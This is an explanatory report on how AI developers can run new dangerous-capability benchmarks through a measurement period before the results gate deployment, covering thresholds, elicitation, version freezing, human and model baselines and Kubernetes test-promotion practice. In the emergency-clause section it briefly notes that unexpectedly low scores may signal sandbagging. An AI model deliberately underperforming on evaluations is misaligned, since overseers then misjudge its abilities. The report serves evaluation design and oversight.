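# Introducing AI capability benchmarks before they affect deployment decisions

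## What a deployment test is and why a new one may start without consequences

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release, partly to find out whether a model could help someone do serious harm. At many of these companies, a worrying result can hold a model back or require the company to add protections first. New tests keep appearing, and whoever adopts one has to decide whether its results should affect releases from the first day. The alternative is to start with a measurement period, during which staff run the test and record the results but no release depends on them.

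A hypothetical company adopts a new benchmark of cyber-attack skill with 100 tasks, each of which requires a model to break into a simulated computer system. The company's next model solves 47, and nobody there has seen a score on this test before. Skilled human attackers might solve 90 of the tasks, or 30. Nobody has tested last year's model, which has been on sale for months without trouble, and it might solve 45 or 4. The release is three weeks away, and the head of safety wants to know whether 47% is alarming, but there is no way to tell yet.

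### Evaluations, thresholds and gates

An *evaluation* is any structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. A *benchmark* is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring rule, so that people can compare models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an industry body, lists two other common methods. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to get harmful help from the model. In a controlled trial, one group of people works with the model while a control group works without it, using web search, for example, and the difference in their results estimates what the model adds.

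A *threshold* is the capability level at which a consequence follows, or the score that represents that level. The level is usually described only in words. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law, has three tiers of cyber capability. Tier 2 covers a model that gives small organisations substantial help, for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". Tier 3 covers a model that, given tools, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems with no human involved. Neither description contains a benchmark score. Somebody has to decide what score on a particular test represents Tier 2, for instance 47% or 70%, and nobody has the data to decide this for a new test.

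A *gate* is a rule under which a test result can delay a deployment or attach conditions to it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version that applied from May 2025 to February 2026, contained a clear gate. Anthropic could deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the policy's thresholds. It could also deploy a model that had passed a threshold once it had put the required safeguards in place and assessed the model again.

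### What safety frameworks contain

That policy is a *safety framework*, a developer's published policy linking capability levels to safeguards and deployment decisions. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, and the frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) calls the core idea "evaluation-gated scaling". A company specifies in advance which capabilities would make it too dangerous to continue without further safeguards. If a model reaches them, the company adds the safeguards or stops.

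*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025 and finds nine recurring elements.

| Element | Companies out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
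| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that draws out the model's full capability | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Accountability, inside and outside the company | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |

All twelve companies promise safeguards, but only seven promise to draw out a model's full ability when they test it, and without that a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. Pistillo also cites researchers who complain that many thresholds, such as "meaningfully improved assistance" in OpenAI's first framework, are worded so loosely that reasonable readers disagree about whether a model has crossed them. A numerical benchmark seems to fix this vagueness, which is one reason to want new tests to affect deployment decisions quickly.

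### From a score to a decision

In practice, a test score seldom decides deployment alone. OpenAI starts with tests that it can run at scale, which measure stand-ins for the dangerous capability, and it sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model has reached a threshold. A low score can help rule the threshold out, but a high score does not prove that the model has reached it, so OpenAI also gathers slower evidence from expert red-teamers, outside consultants and third-party evaluators, and judges all the evidence together. Its internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further safeguards reduce it enough.

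Other companies arrange the steps differently. Microsoft's framework, as quoted by METR, starts with a quick "leading indicator assessment" and reserves a deeper one for models with frontier capabilities. The Emirati company G42 presumes that its model is below the threshold if it scores lower on open benchmarks than an outside model already known to be below the threshold. xAI's framework is unusual in including a numerical limit, allowing deployment only if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

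OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in August 2026 shows how test results can affect decisions even when the evidence is incomplete. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the model did well enough in early tests that the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the higher of its two thresholds. Although OpenAI had not classified the model as Critical, it paused all Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules, and planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations test the model before deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety reviews at two points, before a model moves from research to use by staff and before its public release. The company held back a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its own standards.

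In the invented case the chain breaks at its first link, because nobody has fixed a performance level in advance.

### Why a high score can be bad news

Most benchmarks measure skills a developer wants its model to have, such as writing software. Developers advertise high scores on these performance tests. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) observe in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that static benchmarks are used in both marketing material and deployment criteria, although they are a poor guide to how a model behaves in real use.

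A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests an ability that could enable severe harm, and a high score brings the developer expense and delay. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that tighter security for models with stronger cyber skills had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The tighter security included new monitoring of what the models do, which adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

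A model that finds flaws in software can help both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that the line between desirable and dangerous abilities is sometimes unclear. A company might advertise its 47% score to security professionals while its safety staff worry about the same figure.

### False alarms and misses

A gate can raise a false alarm, delaying a model or adding safeguards when the model lacks the dangerous ability, or it can miss, letting through a dangerous model whose result looked fine. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. A company that acts at a score of 30% on the cyber benchmark will have more false alarms and fewer misses than one that acts at 70%. Reducing both errors requires a better test or a better understanding of the existing one.

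Misses can come to light when people use the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. A limited number of staff used it internally and saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from what it had learned. False alarms are harder to discover, because once the safeguards are on, nobody sees what would have happened without them.

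Both errors are likely with an unfamiliar test, and faulty tasks are one cause. Suppose 20 of the 100 cyber tasks were set up incorrectly and can't be solved. The model has then solved 47 of the 80 solvable tasks, or 59%, so the official score of 47% understates its skill. Other faults raise the score, such as a shortcut that lets the model reach the answer without carrying out an attack.

The score also depends on chance. Generative models can respond differently to the same input, so a model that scored 47 might score 43 or 50 on a second run. The choice of tasks adds further uncertainty. If the 100 tasks are independent draws from a much larger pool, the standard error of the score is √(0.47 × 0.53 / 100), or about 5 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 37% to 57%. A company with a threshold of 50% could not tell which side of it the model belonged on. The company also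 doesn't know how much scores vary between models. A score of 47% would be ordinary if every model of the past two years scored between 40% and 50%, but a large advance if none had passed 10%.

Weak *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to show its full ability, leads to misses in particular. In an October 2024 entry in its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, including letting the model try several times and keeping the best attempt, and prompting it to reason step by step. Anthropic thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. But its testing programme was already a year old, and a team in its first weeks with a new benchmark will probably have more such gaps. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

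Without a comparison group, the company can learn little from a 47% score, even if it is precise and well elicited. Unlike a controlled trial, a benchmark has no built-in comparison group, so someone has to recruit human experts or run older models to create one.

Some developers choose to err towards false alarms. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. This rule makes sense for tests with a track record, but applied to a new test it would flag nearly every strong model, because a company can rule out very little with a score it does not know how to interpret.

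### For and against measuring first

The argument for a measurement period starts from how other instruments became reliable. Weidinger and colleagues point out that early thermometers gave divergent readings, and that the effort to calibrate them led to better instruments and a better understanding of temperature. They want AI tests to be refined repeatedly in a similar way, with researchers checking pre-release results against what happens in use. Developers' own experience supports this. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that pre-set capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concedes that the company cannot specify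 in much detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. If a developer with almost three years of practice cannot do this, a rule based on a month-old benchmark has very little support. Blocking a release because of a faulty score would also make the next warning easier to dismiss.

The argument against starting a test without consequences is mostly about time. Developers release models while the test is still being calibrated, and a dangerous capability missed in those months could cause harm that can't be undone. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the biology question, but the results were ambiguous, and Anthropic notes that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Benchmarks also age quickly, and one that stays useful for only a few months may be obsolete before it affects a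 decision. A developer that earns money from releases has little reason to end the measurement period early. The coding start-up Magic instead treats the lack of a trustworthy test as a reason to stop. Under its policy, which METR quotes, if its models pass a set benchmark score before adequate dangerous-capability evaluations exist, Magic halts further development until they do.

### Degrees of consequence

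A test result can have some effect even when it doesn't decide deployment. At the least, the company records the 47% and tells nobody outside. Publishing the score goes further, even if no rule depends on it, because customers, journalists and regulators can then ask questions. California's SB 53, in the text that METR reproduces, already requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, with the results, by the time they deploy a new frontier model. A requirement to investigate is stronger still. Under G42's framework, a preliminary result that cannot rule out a hazardous skill leads to an in-depth evaluation, and the company decides about safeguards only after that.

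The next step up is to require extra safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections against the misuse and theft of some models, though it was uncertain whether the models' capabilities had passed the thresholds. The most severe step is to block a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign site about OpenAI's governance, quotes court testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed.

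During a measurement period, a company can record, publish and investigate test scores. The test becomes part of a gate once the company must add safeguards or hold a model back because of a score. An investigation that must finish before release is also a gate, even if the company doesn't call it one, because it holds the model back for as long as it lasts.

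## How a measurement period is run

Official guidance covers only parts of a measurement period. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government testers, does not cover how to build an evaluation or interpret its results. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a newer NIST draft with a four-stage method for building a test around an organisation's own objectives.

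Most of the rest comes from practitioners. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains how the British government's AI Security Institute prepares new tests, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* reports what the large developers do. The best precedent for the last step, promotion, comes from software. The maintainers of Kubernetes, an open-source system for running programs across many computers, divide their release tests into "informing" and "blocking" tests. The testing guide for OpenShift, Red Hat's commercial product built on Kubernetes, gives numerical rules for moving a test between the two categories.

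| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Where it appears in AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the target | An account of how a capability leads to harm | A statement of which results would matter | UK AISI, Frontier Model Forum, most safety frameworks |
| Pilot and repair | Draft tasks, older models, human solvers | Working tasks and a list of faults | UK AISI, in part |
| Freeze a version | Tasks, scoring rule, tools, limits | A numbered version and a written plan | UK AISI; some developers |
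| Choose models and elicitation | The frozen version, a list of models | A schedule of runs | UK AISI, Frontier Model Forum, most safety frameworks |
| Record every run | The scheduled runs | Scores, settings, transcripts | UK AISI, in part |
| Decide who sees results | The record | Access lists, publications | UK AISI for access; publication rules are proposals |
| Promote, revise or drop | The full record | A written decision | Proposal, borrowed from software |
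| Emergency clause | An alarming result | An immediate investigation | Proposal; existing practice comes close |

### Stating what the test should detect

A tester starts from a risk model, an account of how a particular person or group could use a capability to cause harm. UK AISI says it cannot turn evaluation results into assessments of risk without one. For the invented benchmark of 100 break-ins, the risk model might describe a small criminal group that has no expert and wants to disable a hospital's network. The prompts should then be the kind a novice would write, and UK AISI suggests taking them from recorded conversations between novices and AI systems. Before anyone sees a score, the team should also write down which results would worry the company.

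This step fails when the target is too narrow. UK AISI found that performance varies greatly between areas of cyber work, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the others. Experts can also pick the wrong obstacle. In an example from the Frontier Model Forum, a model that fails a test of whether it can devise new biological threats might still help an attacker in ways nobody tested. Many tasks are stand-ins because nobody can safely try out large-scale harm, so testers need separate evidence that success on these tasks is related to the ability to cause real harm.

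### Piloting and repairing the tasks

Next, the team gives the draft tasks to a few older models and to people with the relevant skills, to check whether each task can be solved and whether the scoring recognises a correct solution. Automatic graders need checking too. UK AISI uses language models to mark open-ended answers against experts' rubrics, and calibrates their marks against those of human experts.

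Pass rates alone are a poor guide at this stage, as UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* warns. A model scores zero whether it lacked the skill, refused the task, or failed because a tool crashed. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports both refusals and tool faults among 6,390 transcripts of test runs. Someone has to read the transcripts to distinguish a real limit of ability from a fault that an attacker would soon fix.

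Such faults are more dangerous here than in ordinary software testing. When the test infrastructure breaks at OpenShift, the test fails, the release stops and someone complains. An analysis in Red Hat's issue tracker found that infrastructure noise and unreliable tests, rather than real faults in the code, accounted for a significant portion of rejected builds. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a broken tool usually makes the model look safer, so nobody waiting for the release has reason to complain.

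The pilot also shows whether the tasks are too hard. If every model scores zero, the company can't predict whether the next one will score 5 or 50. UK AISI suggests giving partial credit or splitting a hard task into smaller ones with milestones.

OpenShift requires a test to run for at least one sprint, a work cycle of about three weeks, and pass at least 70% of the time before it can become informing. The team that wants the test must also name an alert channel and a manager to contact if it keeps failing. The 70% threshold has no direct equivalent for AI benchmarks, because a model's failure may be the correct result. But an AI company could require a written target, tasks that somebody has solved, a named owner and a review date.

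### Freezing a version

From here on, any change to the test requires a new version number. This includes changes to the scoring rule, the grading model and its instructions, the tools, the number of attempts, and the limits on time and computing power. UK AISI has shown that raising the cap on computing power changes both the measured capability of AI agents and how fast the frontier appears to move. A company that doubled the cap halfway through its measurement period could mistake the effect for progress in the models.

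UK AISI preregisters its tests. Before staff get access to a model, they write, review and approve a plan that covers the risk model, tasks, baselines, scoring, analysis, elicitation protocol and the kind of headline claims they expect to make. The plan leaves final prompts and settings open because testers tune them once they have the model. The Frontier Model Forum says preregistration guards against confirmation bias and changing the criteria afterwards. Only some developers preregister, though, and the Forum considers it sometimes undesirable because testers often discover the flaws in a design only when they run it.

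That objection is much weaker in a measurement period, when no release is waiting and finding flaws is much of the purpose. The team can finish the run, record the flaw and issue version 1.1. It can't compare scores across versions, so if it repairs 20 tasks after testing three models, it has to run those three again or begin a new series.

A frozen test also becomes less reliable over time, since its tasks can leak into training data and a later model may remember the answers. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation, suggests pairing static benchmark results with refreshed and adversarial tests. An easy way to do this is to keep some tasks private and unused until the review.

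### Choosing models, checkpoints and elicitation

Public models are the obvious place to begin because they are available immediately and people already have experience using them. UK AISI built its baselines by periodically running its tests on sets of publicly available systems.

A company testing its own models has to choose which checkpoint (a version saved during training) to test. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing the release version or one very close to it, because methods for extrapolating from earlier checkpoints are not yet reliable. UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models that are available sooner, but has not settled how similar a proxy must be.

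Developers also differ on when to test again. Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model at its first external deployment, and later versions only if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored this policy 10% for evaluation frequency, because a jump in capability may already exceed what the safeguards can handle by the time anyone notices it. It recommends testing at frequent, regular intervals. During a measurement period, regular testing also lets the team see how scores rise in small steps. UK AISI would also retest when a developer adds tools to a deployed model, or when outsiders find better ways of drawing out its abilities.

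Released models refuse many dangerous requests, which hides what they can do. UK AISI therefore asks developers for a "helpful only" version, the ability to switch off safeguards, and access to further training. Testers can also inflate a score by tuning their prompts on the tasks used for scoring, so the institute keeps separate tasks for tuning and testing.

Uneven effort is especially harmful when the aim is to compare models. If engineers spend a month on the new model and an afternoon on last year's, the gap between the scores partly reflects the difference in engineering time. UK AISI considers how much tailored work each model should get to be a key question in building baselines. One reasonable answer is to give every model the same fixed amount of effort, and to make a separate all-out attempt on the strongest model to see how much the standard effort misses.

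### Recording every run

The log should contain every run, including aborted runs and those with embarrassing results, with the version, checkpoint, settings and transcript for each. If staff are allowed to discard runs, they will tend to keep the results they expected.

Public reporting falls far short of this. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 100,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in about half of the cases.

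An evaluation card combines a description of the benchmark, the data from the run and information about the model in one record. It also links each score to the exact subset and metric used to produce it. Reuel and colleagues' wider reporting framework covers pilots and commitments made before a run, but the cards omit these, which are left to preregistration systems because published results seldom contain them. A company that publishes cards from a measurement period should therefore also publish its plan. *EvalSafetyGap* proposes an additional "assurance record" of who ran the test, what access they had, whether anyone managed their conflicts of interest, and what outsiders can inspect.

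### Deciding who sees the results

The results are commercially sensitive, and some could help an attacker. UK AISI divides its staff into groups with named lists, gives access only to those who need it, and uses code names for the company and the testing exercise. Secrecy also protects the integrity of the evaluation, and UK AISI considers a developer's guarantee not to log the institute's prompts one way to preserve it.

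Inside a company, the harder choice is whether the people who decide on a release should see a score that does not yet count. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers may separate testers from decision-makers, which shields the testers from project pressures. This separation does not stop an uncalibrated score from swaying the decision. Kubernetes maintainers have noticed this effect with software tests. In *proposal to add a kubeadm PR blocking test job for k/k*, Ivanov (2024) asked for a test that would block faulty changes to an installation tool. Another maintainer, Antonio Ojea, wanted the test only to report its status at first. He had observed that contributors do not distinguish between failures in required and optional tests. He thought this was an advantage, since contributors would respond to the warning while a faulty test could not block sound code.

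Relying on a benchmark score helps an AI company if the score is right but hurts it otherwise. Hiding the score from the release committee would be worse than showing it, because the committee might then not act on an alarming result. The committee should see the score together with the version number, the known faults and a statement that no threshold exists yet. The company should publish scores on a fixed schedule, because otherwise it could release only the ones that suit it.

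### What the test must show at the review

At the review, the team asks whether the test has become good enough to affect deployment. It should meet four exit criteria.

Repeatability comes first, because nobody can check the rest without it. A model rerun on the same version of the benchmark should get nearly the same score. Under OpenShift's standard, tests that are candidates for blocking should fail spuriously less than 1% of the time. AI benchmarks can't adopt that standard because models vary in their answers. A company can instead set the largest acceptable spread in scores between runs in advance, and NIST has published statistical models for estimating that spread.

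The test should also have few faulty tasks. Someone who did not write the tasks should review a random sample of tasks and transcripts to check that the fault rate is within a limit set beforehand, such as 2%.

The benchmark must also leave room for scores to rise. If the best model already solves 90 of the 100 break-ins, a better model can solve at most 10 more. The Frontier Model Forum asks that a benchmark distinguish between models, whatever their absolute scores.

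The link to real harm is the hardest criterion to meet. A test can be repeatable, clean and far from saturated but measure little more than skill at puzzles. The Forum admits that developers often do too little to assess whether benchmarks are valid. Controlled trials with people provide better evidence. UK AISI uses them to learn what level of capability might be of concern, then tracks that level with cheaper automated tests. These trials are slow, so the team should start one well before the review.

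A test that meets all four criteria is ready for promotion. If a test has fixable faults, the company revises it and gives it a new version number. The company drops a test that is saturated or has no credible link to harm.

### How Kubernetes promotes its tests

Kubernetes runs automated tests, which it calls jobs, at regular intervals. Its *testing strategy* describes two sets of jobs, informing and blocking, used to decide whether a release is healthy. The rules are even stricter for tests that block individual code changes, and the maintainers want proof of these tests' stability, reliability and performance. Under the guidelines, a release-blocking job may take up to two hours, which the maintainer Benjamin Elder called far too slow for a check on every change.

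Promotion starts with a public request. In *Updating release blocking & informing alpha/beta coverage*, Elder (2025) asked to move one job from informing to blocking and to add five others to the informing set. Reviewers check whether people can use the results. In *Promoting Windows Unit Test CI job to release-informing*, Rossetti (2025) requested informing status for a set of Windows tests, but the results pages would not load, and Elder wanted them fixed first. Maintainers can also make a test non-binding on purpose. In *Feature Approvers and Authors Please Read*, Elder (2026) announced jobs that run on every change to the list of features but are not required for merging, and strongly advised authors to look at the failures anyway.

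According to Kubernetes' *managing e2e tests*, maintainers also demote jobs, removing them from the release dashboards if they fail consistently or give erratic results.

OpenShift's guide has the more detailed timetable. After the first sprint, a job must spend at least two more sprints as informing before its owners can ask for blocking status, which makes at least nine weeks in all. The owners must then respond to a breakage within four working hours. A job that stays informing for two releases loses its informing status.

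Elder wrote that some of Kubernetes's release-blocking tests turn out to catch few real breakages, and that running them on every code change may then not be worthwhile. It would be dangerous to judge dangerous-capability evaluations the same way. An evaluation that has never detected a dangerous capability may be working perfectly, because no model has had that capability yet.

### When the period ends, and who ends it

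OpenShift's nine weeks serve to collect enough runs. The guide also lets engineers run a job many times in a short window and seek blocking status sooner. This shortcut doesn't fully work for AI testers, because repeated runs of one model show only whether the test is repeatable. They also need results from different models, and there might be one new model in six months or eight.

A measurement period that ends after a set number of models have been tested guarantees a minimum amount of data but is easy to manipulate. If the number is ten, a developer could end the period in an afternoon by submitting near-identical versions of one model, or prolong it indefinitely by withholding the tenth. The count therefore needs conditions, such as including models from several developers and generations. The rule could require at least ten sufficiently different models, with a review within six months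 even if that count has not been reached. Older public models could fill most of the quota in the first weeks.

In OpenShift, people make the final decision. Meeting the numerical requirements only entitles a team to ask for its test to be promoted, and the guide calls inclusion in the broader check on a release's readiness "more of a business decision than an algorithmic one". Its one automatic rule removes a test's informing status if nobody promotes it. That suits software, where the team that wants the test has a reason to do the work. Under the same rule, an AI developer could keep an unwanted test from counting simply by waiting.

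Automatic promotion on a set date removes that temptation, but it could let a broken test hold up releases. A committee can account for a test's faults, but it can also stall. Elder had to post a reminder twelve days after the 2025 request, even without commercial stakes. The better default is for promotion to take effect on the set date unless a committee publishes the criterion that the test fails, the planned repair and a new date. Some committee members should have no responsibility for the release schedule.

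### Cheap tests first

There is a good argument that tests that take little work are enough for models that are nowhere near dangerous, as long as full testing is in place before models approach the dangerous level. An easier version of a test gives earlier warning, and it provides more information while models still score zero on the hard version. UK AISI's pilot arrangement is similar. Its automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting. Worrying or surprising results lead to one or two weeks of manual work and then, if necessary, to expert red-teaming and human trials that take several weeks.

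The argument depends on how well the quick test predicts the full one. If it predicts poorly, the company has to set its alarm threshold lower. UK AISI lists this problem among its open questions, including the possibility that a quick test misses a real danger. Weak elicitation also requires a wider margin, and the gap between decent and excellent elicitation can be large and hard to predict. A company that starts building the full test only when the alarm sounds has to be prepared to pause until the test is ready. It is safer to run the full test's measurement period early, on models still far from the danger level.

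### The emergency clause

Sometimes a test that does not yet count toward deployment decisions gives a result too alarming to ignore. An emergency clause lets the company act on that result without promoting the test. Kubernetes has such an exception in practice. Ivanov reported that its informing jobs for upgrades had in effect already been blocking releases, because nobody wants to ship a broken upgrade command.

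AI developers come close to this. The Frontier Model Forum says that a significant jump in early indicators may warrant immediate investigation and, if further tests confirm it, tighter security for the rest of training. OpenAI also paused its Astra work based on early results. A written clause for tests in a measurement period is still only a proposal.

The trigger should be something that a faulty test is unlikely to produce. A total score is a bad choice because the company does not yet know what it means. OpenShift uses a better pattern, in which only part of an informing test can block a release. One such check requires at least one successful installation across a group of jobs. On the cyber benchmark, the team could mark five tasks that require finding an unknown flaw in well-defended software. If a model solves any of them, and an expert confirms from the transcript that the attack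 is genuine, the head of safety hears about it the same day and the release waits while red-teamers investigate by other means.

The hold applies only to that model and ends with the investigation. A vague trigger such as "a concerning result" would let managers dismiss every warning or treat every high score as an emergency. The team should also check unexpectedly low scores, which the Forum notes may point to a broken set-up or sandbagging. It should log each use of the clause, and each refusal to use it, for the review. A false alarm shows where the test needs repair, and a confirmed alarm is a strong reason to promote the test early.

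## Baseline scores: what a result is compared with

At the end of a measurement period, a company needs a *baseline score* to interpret the scores it has logged. A baseline score is the result of a stated comparison group on the same test. The group can consist of people, earlier models, or a reference system that all testers use. Each kind of baseline helps answer a different question and goes out of date in a different way.

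Suppose the invented company has enlarged its cyber benchmark to 200 pass-or-fail tasks. Three of its models, released three months apart, scored 31%, 38% and 47%. Twenty security experts took the same test and averaged 62%, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals differ) of 15 points. The newest model is 15 points below the average expert, but the company's models have gained 16 points in six months.

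### People as the baseline

People are the most natural comparison because readers know roughly what a virologist or a security engineer can do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting AI tests of chemical and biological skill. Under these criteria, a company that uses a human baseline should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how it recruited them, their scores with a margin of error, and the time, tools and incentives they had. STREAM covers only the reporting, so a badly run test can satisfy it if the company describes what it did.

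What a baseline can show depends on who takes the test. Comparing a model with experts shows whether it could replace a specialist whom an attacker can't hire, while comparing it with novices shows whether it knows more than an untrained attacker. McCaslin and colleagues warn that the word "expert" can cover people whose expertise has little to do with the threat. On the cyber benchmark, professionals who break into clients' systems might average 62% and network administrators 35%, and a company could truthfully call either group experts.

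The number of experts tested also matters. With 20 experts, the standard error of their average is 15/√20, or 3.4 points. For a group this small, a 95% margin is about 2.1 standard errors, or 7 points, so the true average for experts of this kind probably lies between 55% and 69%. With only five experts, the margin would be about 19 points, and the company couldn't tell whether its 47% model was worse than the average expert. The margin applies only to the average, and individual scores vary much more. If they follow a bell curve, about one expert in six scores below 47%, so the model is already better than some professionals.

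One way to choose the sample size is to keep recruiting until the results settle. *PICon* (2026), which tests whether AI personas answer consistently, increased its human sample from 20 to 63 in five waves and stopped when the averages no longer changed significantly. Each new total included all the earlier participants, so this check could detect only a large shift. A stable average also does not correct a skewed sample. The participants had recruited one another, and the sample leaned towards Koreans. *Think Fast* (2026), which studies how long a task AI models can complete without writing out their reasoning, recruited through its researchers' professional networks. It collected 733 attempts at problems but could not state how many people had made them, because its two sets of records shared no identifier.

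Human baselines are also expensive. If each of the 200 break-ins takes an expert half an hour, one expert needs 100 hours for the whole test, and 20 experts need 2,000. In a sample report that McCaslin and colleagues wrote to illustrate good practice, experts receive $200 an hour plus bonuses for high scores. At that rate the baseline would cost $400,000 before bonuses. Most companies would instead give each expert a selection of tasks. They would then have to compare the experts with the model on those same tasks, because an average over easy tasks is a poor guide to performance on the full test. The time limit can also distort the result, because an expert who has to stop after 30 minutes may fail a task that a criminal could finish over a weekend. McCaslin and colleagues therefore suggest imitating a real attacker's conditions where possible.

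By 2026, letting people use the internet can mean letting them use an AI model, and studies differ in whether they allow this. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of cognitive abilities in language models, has a human baseline of 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 IT engineers, who were not allowed to use search engines or chatbots. For *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), researchers disabled copying and pasting and told 195 participants that anyone who used AI would be rejected. The 424 participants in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) could consult AI tools but not rely on them exclusively, so their scores describe people working with AI. On the cyber benchmark, that kind of baseline would help show what a new model adds to existing tools, but not whether the model matches unaided experts.

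Pay affects how hard people try. Participants in *AwarenessBench* received a flat $70 for up to five hours' work if their answers passed quality checks. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* offered 10 cents for every correct answer. People on a flat fee have less reason to persist with a hard question, and may try less hard, as students do on tests that don't count. In McCaslin and colleagues' sample report, the company also asks the experts afterwards how hard they tried.

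### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures how well an AI model can solve practical problems in laboratory work with viruses. Researchers mainly from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety built it. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter article *An Expert Virology Benchmark*, the test had 322 questions combining text and images. Virologists with PhD-level training wrote and checked them, choosing problems whose answers are hard to find by searching the web. Experts with internet access averaged 22.1%, eWeek reported. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. It also beat 94% of the individual virologists it was compared with on questions from each person's own field.

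The experts' average of 22.1% is low partly because the marking is strict. In the recommended format, each question lists several statements, and an answer is marked correct only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect one. A virologist who finds four of the five correct statements scores zero on that question. With four statements, a random guess succeeds about once in 16 tries, compared with once in four when there is a single correct answer to pick. The average therefore doesn't mean that virologists are usually wrong in the laboratory, and it is useful only for comparison with models marked the same way.

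AI companies have not always made that comparison possible. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked three companies' reports from spring 2025 against STREAM. OpenAI tested o3 and Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on an early variant of VCT, with slightly different questions and the easier single-answer format. The Gemini report also omitted the human scores.

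The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models, which it somewhat outperformed. The same results looked more serious when Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications. The model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. On VCT, the comparison overstates the model's relative performance because the experts answered in the harder format.

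The easier format may also have hidden progress. In OpenAI's report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. But when SecureBio tested them in the recommended format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that 59% may have been close to the highest score the easier format allowed.

People's abilities change slowly, so a human baseline mostly goes out of date because models overtake it. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for the 107 questions that need no images in VCT-V2, a revised version with 279 questions. Experts had averaged 21.1% on these 107 questions. The company's Beam model scored 52%, and GLM-5.2, the best of the 13 open models compared, scored 56.4%. On a related test about human pathogens, a score of 31% is enough to beat the median expert, and all 13 models scored between 48% and 61%.

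None of those scores is low enough to help rule out a danger, but they don't prove one either, because answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. Reflection AI notes that VCT does not measure success in the laboratory or how much a model improves a user's work there. McCaslin and colleagues allow a company to leave out the human baseline when weaker models already score far above it, provided the company explains why and offers another comparison.

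### Earlier models as the baseline

Earlier models are much cheaper to test than people, and comparing a new model with them shows whether it can do more than the models people already have. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the leading companies, uses the best models of early 2024 as a baseline. The developer checks that its model scores below them on general benchmarks, and well below both them and human experts on cheap tests of hazardous skills. If the model reaches any of these limits, the developer has to begin more thorough testing and prepare stronger safeguards.

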